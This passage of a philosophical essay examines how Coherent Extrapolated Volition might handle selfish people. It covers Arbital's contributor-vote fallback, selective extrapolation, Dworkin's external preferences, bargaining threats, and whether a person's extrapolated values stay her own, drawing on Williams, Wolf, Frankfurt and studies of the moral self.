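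Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people will probably spend a larger share of their resources on others in future, but that we have no strong reason to expect them to spend most of their resources this way. So a proposal like CEV needs a way to handle people who remain selfish.

### The "selfish bastards" problem

One answer is that many selfish wishes cancel out. If everyone in a city wants to own all of it, each wish has one supporter and everyone else against it, so the AI would act on none of them. Yudkowsky expects the same of hatred. The wishes of Indians who hate Pakistan and Pakistanis who hate India would conflict, while those of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, would reinforce each other. In 1951, Rawls similarly expected individual leanings to cancel out across many judges.

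But cancelling protects only the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates. Selfish people can easily agree to exploit somebody who has no vote. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of humanity would turn out to care about fairness. The other 80% might accept a rule that people with computing power may do anything they like with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. The rule wouldn't harm the 80%, and its victims couldn't vote against it because they wouldn't exist yet.

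Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but refused to build in a safeguard. He thought any addition might introduce mistakes or rule out something that made more sense than the programmers realised. He also thought that programmers who adjusted the result until they liked it would have taken over the world. They could still switch the AI off, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the outcome. After a refusal, they might start again from something else, such as an idealised human with an initial push toward altruism. But he would allow them only about three attempts, because he thought anyone who tried sixteen starting points would just be looking for the answer she wanted.

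Arbital discusses a harsher version called the "selfish bastards" problem, in which 90% of people would accept the enslavement of artificial people as long as they themselves were among the owners, and no reasonable extrapolation would change this. They would also gain so much from it that even a determined minority couldn't outweigh them. The people who fund and build the AI belong to the other 10%. They would like to be fair to the rest of humanity, but being fair to the would-be owners would be terrible for the slaves.

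In the first step of the remedy, the AI extrapolates everyone on Earth as though nobody were going to check the result. If an extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI removes this worry, because otherwise the check could influence what people appear to want.

Next, the AI extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, giving more weight to those who contributed more. They vote for or against everyone's CEV as a whole and can't amend it. They are supposed to decide only whether the result is too horrible to allow, so the AI removes any thought that they might get something better by voting no. If they approve the CEV, the AI acts on it.

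If the contributors reject it, the AI extrapolates humanity again to produce a fallback. It starts with everyone but leaves out the decision processes that, given unchecked power, would not care about other people's welfare or extrapolate their wishes. The contributors then vote on the fallback. If they approve it, the AI acts on it. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again about what to do.

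Arbital defends the fallback as poetic justice. Suppose Viktor complains that the builders have no right to leave him out. They can reply that he would do the same to them, and that if acting unilaterally is acceptable, they may act unilaterally against him. This is a good reply to someone who thinks powerful people may do as they please, but it is less convincing if Viktor thinks he ought to respect others and would merely give in to temptation if nobody could stop him, since he never claimed that this was acceptable. More self-control might save him from exclusion, but as Arbital concedes, that raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

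### How the fallback differs from Rawls's condition

Rawls leaves aside judgments that people make before they reflect if they stand to gain from those judgments. The fallback applies after people have reflected, and it excludes dispositions because of how they would lead people to treat others, whether or not those people have a personal stake.

Marta's view of the cap fails Rawls's no-gain test. The fallback would keep it, along with the rest of her outlook, unless a better-informed Marta would still disregard her tenants if she had unchecked power. A man who owns nothing and has never thought about rents would pass Rawls's test, but if he would be a callous dictator, the fallback would leave out at least the part of him responsible for that.

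The fallback therefore avoids Kelly and McGrath's objection, because it wouldn't exclude Joseph for judging that a landlord had wronged him. But it requires predicting how people would behave with a degree of power that almost none of them have ever had. Sophia Auld was kind to Frederick Douglass before owning people changed her. If absolute power would change most people in the same way, even after extrapolation, the fallback would exclude a large part of humanity. It might also exclude some harmless wishes, such as Viktor's wish for a quiet old age, if they belong to the same decision process as his disregard for others. The people still included would care about him and probably take such wishes into account, but he would be relying on their kindness.

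The contributors who vote have a more familiar conflict of interest, since the result affects them. Arbital limits their choice to everyone's CEV, the fallback or a shutdown, so a selfish contributor has little room to ask for anything in particular. But the vote still gives people who worked on the project a veto that others don't have, and those who contributed more get a larger share of it.

### Choosing whom to extrapolate

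If we expect some people to remain selfish, we could extrapolate the values of only the people we trust. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* proposes Nobel Prize winners, preferably excluding Peace Prize winners. Its reasons are partly practical, since scanning a few hundred brains would be much easier than scanning seven billion, and a fairly similar group would be more likely to agree on something. The post also argues that scientists who have dedicated their lives to their work seem more likely to turn out kind than people in general. It gives little weight to the objection that everyone else loses a vote, calling disenfranchisement "a drop in the ocean" compared with all the joy and suffering at stake.

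This argument would be strong if we knew how to identify kind people. One reader objected that Nobel Prize winners differ from other people mainly in being cleverer, and CEV already asks what people would want if they were cleverer. Great scientists needn't be especially good people. The post also concedes that a small group might all come under the influence of one person or ideology.

The people who choose the group may also favour themselves without noticing. The post worries that the rest of humanity might outweigh values such as taking joy in the world as science describes it. Someone who loves science would naturally worry about this, just as a priest might worry about losing reverence. Yudkowsky objects that programmers who look for "wise" and "kind" people by their own criteria are taking over the world by proxy. He asks what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were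 building such an AI and sincerely feared they might be mistaken. He would tell them to include everyone, so he does the same.

This is the role-reversal test applied to the designers. The selective proposal rejects the test, arguing that one can judge al-Qaeda's choice to be worse than choosing all of humanity, and choosing Nobel Prize winners to be better. That may well be true, but al-Qaeda's programmers would say the same about their own choice, just as sincerely.

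Yudkowsky applies a kind of disinterest condition to advice about whom to include. If a man called Dennis advises him to hand the world to Dennis, he deletes the name before reading the advice, which leaves no recommendation. However, a person can favour herself without using her name, as Firth's condition allowed. A comment on the Arbital page lists rival proposals. Carol, who is rich, wants to weight people by their present influence, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to include future generations. Both have arguments and name nobody, but each picks a rule that suits her.

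Giving every living person equal weight is less likely to look like favouritism, but according to the same comment it would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators. If the purpose is to keep people from fighting over the AI, equal weight may leave those best placed to fight with a reason to do so.

### Two people want a flat and a third has an opinion

Even if everyone starts with equal weight, some people may end up counting for more. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this problem for utilitarians, who claim to count each person once. People have preferences about their own lives and what Dworkin called external preferences, about how others fare. He wanted to exclude external preferences because counting them gives some people double weight.

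Suppose Joseph and Daniel want the same flat, and Joseph wants it slightly more. Ruth lives across the street and has nothing to gain either way, but she would like Daniel to get it because he is white.

| | Wish that Joseph gets the flat | Wish that Daniel gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph | 6 | 0 |
| Daniel | 0 | 5 |
| Ruth | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 8 |
| Total without Ruth's external preference | 6 | 5 |

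If we add up all the preferences, Daniel gets the flat, but without Ruth's preference, Joseph would get it. Daniel's need counts twice, through his own preference and Ruth's, while Joseph's need counts only once. The sums would be the same if Ruth liked Daniel and had nothing against Joseph, so the double weight doesn't depend on prejudice.

Now suppose all three state their wishes as moral judgments about who ought to get the flat. Rawls's no-gain test would set aside Joseph's and Daniel's judgments, because each stands to gain, and keep Ruth's. Dworkin's filter keeps what the two men want for themselves and drops what Ruth wants for them. The results are opposite because the filters serve different purposes. Rawls's test is meant to find an unbiased opinion about who should get the flat, so a personal stake is a reason for suspicion. Dworkin's filter is meant to give everyone's interests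 equal weight, so it counts personal stakes and leaves out Ruth's wish because she has none.

CEV is supposed to find out what people think is right after reflection and also to treat them fairly when they want different things, so we can't apply either filter to all of its inputs. Applying Dworkin's filter throughout would make the "selfish bastards" problem worse. Suppose two people would each gain 1 unit from enslaving artificial beings, and a third objects with a strength of 5. The total is 2 − 5 = −3, so they don't do it. Dworkin's filter would drop the third person's objection because it concerns how others fare, and the total would then be +2. Counting her objection doesn't give the artificial beings double weight, because their interests aren't otherwise counted.

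Armstrong compares several ways of combining people's preferences in *Combining individual preference utility functions*. We could weight everyone's preferences by their intensity and add them up, but this might give a majority too much power. We could remove all preferences about other people, as Dworkin would, but this would also remove most preferences about society and culture, including the wish that others have basic rights. Or we could remove only anti-altruistic preferences, meaning preferences for others to suffer. A preference to punish someone would then still count if its aim was to deter crime or satisfy a victim, but not if its aim was abstract justice.

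The last option keeps the objection to slavery, and Armstrong thinks most people might accept it, since they tend to care more about their own lives than about controlling others. He admits that the option is hard to define. It is unclear, for example, whether a man who wants higher status wants others to have less. Ruth's case presents the same difficulty, because she can say that she wants Daniel to have a home and does not want Joseph to go without one.

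### Bargaining and threats

People could also bargain, so that a minority gives up something it cares little about to get something it cares about a lot. Forethought's essay suggests that if the majority would lose very little by treating artificial beings well, the people who care about this could trade for it. Arbital similarly predicts that a small group of committed vegans could protect animals, since most people would gain little from hurting them.

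But the result depends heavily on what happens if the bargaining fails. Thomas Cederborg criticized a version in which a randomly chosen person then becomes dictator, and Yudkowsky accepts the criticism in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023. Suppose that 1% of people truly want everyone else to live in hell, that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and that any other dictator would create heaven. For an ordinary person, the lottery then has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. She would be better off agreeing to a future that is worth nothing to her, so the 1% could demand nearly everything.

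Armstrong's third option would help here, because it removes the wish for others to suffer. It wouldn't stop someone who makes threats only for gain. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a bargain between Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources, even though she has no wish for them to suffer.

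## Without self-interest, are the values still that person's?

Removing all self-interest from an extrapolation might guard against what selfish people would agree to do to others, but it could also remove whatever distinguishes one person's values from another's. Suppose we did this to Marta and one of her tenants. We would drop their judgments of the rent cap, then her wish for higher rents and his for lower ones, and so on through everything that either of them stands to gain from. If all that remains is that suffering is bad and that people should keep their promises, the two results would be identical. Both would describe Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined bystander who understands a dispute but has no stake in it.

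One worry is that discounting self-interested judgments will make different people's values come out alike, and another is that a person will lose something that mattered to her. These are separate worries, because two sisters who share all their convictions have lost nothing by agreeing, while Marta's extrapolated values could be unlike anyone else's and still leave out what she cared about most.

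Discounting self-favouring judgments would make people's values the same only if their disinterested judgments agreed, and often they don't. Marta thinks the city may not take a stranger's garden without paying. The landlord across the street, who has just as much to lose from the cap, might think that only well-being matters and that the road was worth it. If we removed their judgments about the cap, they would still disagree about the garden. The worry about loss is more serious, especially if we also remove what people want for their own lives.

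### Projects, saints and what people can't help caring about

Bernard Williams used the term "categorical desires" for desires that give a person a reason to go on living. He contrasted them with desires that assume she will be alive, such as wanting a painless old age. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* describes his idea of a ground project as a categorical desire that is closely tied to a person's existence, gives her life meaning, carries her into the future, and may conflict radically with morality. Suppose Marta has spent twenty years restoring her building and can't imagine stopping before she has finished the staircase.

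Ground projects needn't be selfish. Williams allowed for altruistic ones and ones that require self-sacrifice, and Marta's restoration may cost her more than it earns. But if she judges that the city should give grants to people who restore old staircases, Rawls's no-gain test would treat her judgment like that of a speculator who wants the city to subsidise speculation, because she too stands to gain.

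In Williams's best-known example of a threat to someone's projects, the man would lose money by sticking to them. George is a chemist who badly needs work, and a colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and the research will go faster. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this attacked George's integrity, because following this advice would mean treating the convictions on which he has built his life as one more item in a calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to explain how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects.

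Rawls's no-gain test would keep George's conviction, because acting on it costs him a salary. So this objection counts against replacing a person with an impartial spectator, but not against every way of discounting judgments that benefit the person making them.

In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) considers a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, someone close to the impartial spectator. A saint who spends all his time feeding the hungry has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. An Olympic swimmer also gives up a lot, but because she wants one thing more than others. Wolf argues that the desire to be as good as possible tends to take over a person's other desires, so that the saint either has no strong desires of his own or refuses to act on them. Such a life seems to require "the lack or the denial of the existence of an identifiable, personal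 self".

Wolf argues that a sharp wit or skill at the cello is a good quality, which people ought to like, so we have reasons that aren't particularly selfish to prefer a life with room for it. She isn't defending selfishness, and says that an appeal to our egoistic side would at best beg the question against the saint. She finds that the ideal of a thoroughgoing egoist lacks a personal self just as the saint does, presumably because the egoist also values everything for the sake of one thing.

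Wolf also extends Williams's complaint about "one thought too many" from love to other interests. The complaint applies, for example, to someone who grows roses for the general happiness rather than for their beauty. An extrapolation could likewise keep Marta's staircase for the wrong reason.

Still, Wolf is asking what kind of life is good to lead, and Marta might become a dull saint and still be the same person. Real saints may not be dull. Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replied to Wolf that it is easier to think of St Francis as eccentric than as lacking individuality, and that people have often found saints offensively truthful. This is some evidence that people can care very little about their own advantage without becoming alike. But Marta may not want to be a saint, and Wolf cites George Orwell's remark that many people genuinely don't.

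The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt had a different way of identifying which concerns are a person's own. According to *Book Review*'s summary of his *The Importance of What We Care About*, caring about something means having a long-term personal investment in it, and people often don't choose what they care about. Caring can lead to what he called volitional necessity, in which a person feels compelled to act but doesn't feel that the compulsion has overcome her will. If a developer offered Marta a good price for the half-restored building, she might not be able to bring herself to sell.

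Frankfurt contrasted this with an unwilling addict, who takes a drug while wishing he didn't want it. Scanlon, discussing this case, notes that a desire might count as truly part of us because of its role in our lives or its relation to our other desires, even if we never freely adopted it.

On this view, whether self-interest belongs to a person depends on her attitude to it. If Marta is ashamed of how much she thinks about her rents, her interest in them resembles an addict's unwanted craving, and discounting it would bring the extrapolation closer to what she stands for. But the landlord Viktor isn't ashamed of his selfishness, so it is his own.

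### Why listen to an improved version of yourself?

Even if an extrapolation keeps Marta's projects, she can still ask why she should care what an improved version of herself thinks. Rosati (1995) raises this problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* for theories that identify a person's good with what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Rosati calls this fully informed self the Ideal Advisor. Her examples are choices that shape what a person comes to value, such as the choice between a religious and a secular life.

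Norlin (1995) reviews her two arguments. The first is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and her adviser may care about other things. Suppose someone freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them. But if the person herself has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may leave her unmoved, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. The second argument is that an adviser who could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and a callous one would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality on which to base a preference for either.

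Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown such an adviser to be impossible, and he considers it an empirical question whether people would care what their adviser said. He also points out that her arguments apply only to advisers who know everything about the options. Rosati might accept an adviser who knew as much as the person is capable of knowing.

Rosati was writing about what is good for a person, and discounting self-interest would make the problem worse there. An adviser without self-interest has no special concern for Marta and would advise her like a well-informed stranger. We therefore shouldn't remove Marta's self-interest when asking what she would want for her own life. A stranger's detachment is less of a problem when we ask what she would think of the rent cap.

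Even then, the discount should be narrow. Murphy (1999) reports David Sobel's related objection that the limitations full information removes play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value things as we do. So Marta, like Joseph, should keep what she has learned from her position.

### What people count as the self

Most of these arguments rely on philosophers' own sense of what matters to a person. Strohminger and Nichols (2014) surveyed other people's views in *The essential moral self*. In one study, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who needs a partial brain transplant after a car accident. In different versions, he came out of surgery unchanged or without one mental capacity, such as his memories, desires or moral conscience. Participants then rated how strongly they disagreed that he was still Jim. In another study, 209 people rated how much a person would change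 after taking a pill that removed a single trait. In a third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much various changes would alter the friend's true self.

| Study | Change in desires or preferences | Change in morality |
|---|---|---|
| Brain transplant (1 to 7) | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Pill (0 to 100) | 40.4 | 60.7 |
| Old friend (0 to 100) | 31.1 | 62.3 |

Higher numbers mean a greater change of identity, and 4 was neutral in the first study. So participants on average still judged a man who had lost every desire, including any ground projects, to be slightly more Jim than not. Of the non-moral desires in the pill study, wanting to be a doctor was perhaps the closest to a ground project, and removing it scored only 35.5.

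The results also count against the idea that a person is whatever distinguishes her from others. Almost everyone has a conscience, yet people thought losing it changed Jim the most. In the study of the old friend, people thought rarer changes affected the friend's true self less. If ordinary people are right, Marta could agree with her neighbours on every moral question without being any less herself.

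But these findings don't show that we can safely remove selfishness, because selfishness is itself a moral trait. People judged that becoming selfish would change the old friend's true self by 63.1 points and that becoming generous would change it by 61.0. So people who answer this way should expect Marta to become a rather different person if an extrapolation makes her much less selfish. In *the self is moral*, Levine summarises research in which people said they would decline a pill to improve their moral character, because taking it would mean abandoning their selves.

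Participants were also judging someone else, and Strohminger and Nichols suggest that a person's desires and preferences may define her more to herself than to others. Many of the preferences on their lists were minor, such as liking talk radio or hating gardening. People also differ in how much extra weight they give moral information. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that those with more psychopathic traits gave it less extra weight than others did, or no extra weight.

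Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found a more serious problem with using the true self as a standard. In their first study, observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered good than in behaviour they considered bad. A second study replicated this result and showed that observers' own moral values influenced what they took another person's true self to be. This bias doesn't seem to extend to every part of a person. *Reply to decision letter #372*, which concerns a later replication, reports that people rated changes for the better and changes for the worse as reflecting the "surface self" to almost the same degree (47.4 and 47.6, respectively).

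Joshua Knobe has also discussed a man called Pierpont, who disapproved of his own homosexual desires because of his church's teaching. According to the Practical Ethics blog, the public tends to say that the desires show who he really is, while most philosophers say that deeply held commitments and values define a person. Both answers are plausible, and people may choose between them partly based on what they think of homosexuality.

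Someone extrapolating Marta's values could easily do the same. A tenants' organiser might see the real Marta in her decision one winter to let a family stay without paying, and attribute her view of the cap to money, while the secretary of the landlords' association might see her in her defence of property and attribute her leniency to weakness. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, connect beliefs about the true self to a similar moral bias in judgments of what a person values, which is what an extrapolator has to judge. An extrapolator who discards Marta's view of the cap because it "isn't really her" may be doing so only because he disagrees with it.

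Choosing an extrapolator with a low opinion of people wouldn't necessarily help. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* found that even misanthropes tend to think the true self is good, as do people in three cultures that emphasise people's dependence on each other.

### Keeping the wish and discounting the judgment

A discount doesn't have to depend on the idea of a true self. If it applies only to moral judgments, as Rawls's condition does, Marta keeps her wish for a higher income, her staircase and her love for her son, while her judgment that the rent cap is unjust loses weight. Anyone weighing the interests of everyone in the city would still have to count her lost rent as a loss to her, but wouldn't count it again as an injustice that she sees only because of that loss.

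The moral-self experiments suggest an objection. This approach reduces the influence of people's moral views while protecting their preferences, which participants considered less essential. But Jim lost his whole conscience, whereas only one of Marta's judgments would be given less weight. She would keep her honesty and her belief that the city should pay for what it takes. Her judgment of the cap also tells us little about her moral character if the rents produced it. But if they didn't, we would be discounting a real conviction, so this approach is only as reliable as our evidence that she is biased.

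Preferences are harder to separate from moral judgments when the judgment is that a person may live her own life. Marta thinks she is allowed to spend her savings on the staircase, even though the money would do more good elsewhere. This moral judgment favours her. If we excluded it, she would still want to finish the staircase, but her other moral views might require her to give the money away.

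We have good reason to keep this judgment because it passes the role-reversal test. Marta probably thinks it is permissible for her tenants to spend their savings on motorbikes and holidays too. Wolf would go further and deny that people always need moral permission to pursue what they care about.

### A sincere egoist

This separation is least useful for Viktor, a sincere ethical egoist. He believes that everyone, tenants included, should look after their own interests, so he thinks he ought to do what he already wants.

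We could apply the no-gain test to each of Viktor's judgments separately. He thinks he ought to fight the rent cap, and we set this aside because he would gain. He also thinks his tenants ought to campaign for the cap, and we keep this because he would lose. We would be left with the view that everyone except Viktor should pursue their own interests, which nobody holds.

Viktor's general principle isn't clearly self-favouring. If his tenants accepted it, they might stop paying rent whenever they could get away with it, and a sensible egoist would rather live among altruists. He also passes the role-reversal test if he says that as a tenant he would support the cap and expect his landlord to oppose it. The no-gain test therefore gives us little reason to discount the principle, and if we keep it, he can use it to derive the excluded judgment again.

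Viktor might still have adopted egoism because it suited him. Perhaps he was a socialist until he bought his first building. But if we discount his egoism for this reason, we need something to replace it. Marta's other judgments can replace her view of the cap. But if Viktor's present morality consists only of egoism, and none of his earlier views survive, the replacement has to come from someone else. If we supplied equal concern for everyone, we really would be attributing an impartial spectator's values to Viktor.

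Two consistent egoists also show why we needn't worry much about people having the same moral principles. They would agree completely about what each person ought to do, but they would still be easy to tell apart, because one might want a vineyard and the other a seat in parliament.

We may well think that Viktor's egoism is wrong, and that gives us reason to argue with him and to protect other people from him, which the fallback for CEV tries to do. But on Scanlon's descriptive reading of reflective equilibrium, it doesn't justify reporting that Viktor values something else.

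### The person's own wish to be fair

Marta might want the discount. Suppose she says she would hate to be someone who calls things unjust because they cost her money. Rosati's objection would then be much weaker, because the discount would carry out one of her own wishes and the result would depend on something the actual Marta cares about. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati similarly, by counting a person's ideals among her motivations.

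But a wish to be fair doesn't justify every discount. Marta may want to give her tenants a proper hearing without wanting to care as much about every other building as she does about her own. She may also want to be fair without wanting somebody else to decide when she has failed. For example, she might be willing to list the best arguments for the cap but object to a stranger subtracting four points from her rating. An interviewer could ask her which of these she would accept, preferably before anyone mentions the cap.

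It is also easy to say that one wants to be fair. We would have better evidence if Marta had once returned a deposit that she could easily have kept. Without such evidence, we may see the wish where it doesn't exist. Most of us think fairness is good, and research on the true self suggests that this makes us more likely to believe that other people are fair deep down. Someone who insists that Viktor really wants to be fair may therefore be describing his own values more than Viktor's.

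A person who doesn't care about being fair may still want her moral judgments to be correct. Suppose Marta is such a person, and she believes the rent cap is unjust because it would leave future tenants without homes. If she ignored the evidence that it wouldn't because of the rent she collects, she has made a mistake by her own standards and has a reason to want it corrected.

Viktor thinks the money should influence him, so nothing he cares about justifies the discount. Other people may have good moral reasons to give his views less influence over decisions that affect them, but they should do so openly and not claim that he would have agreed.
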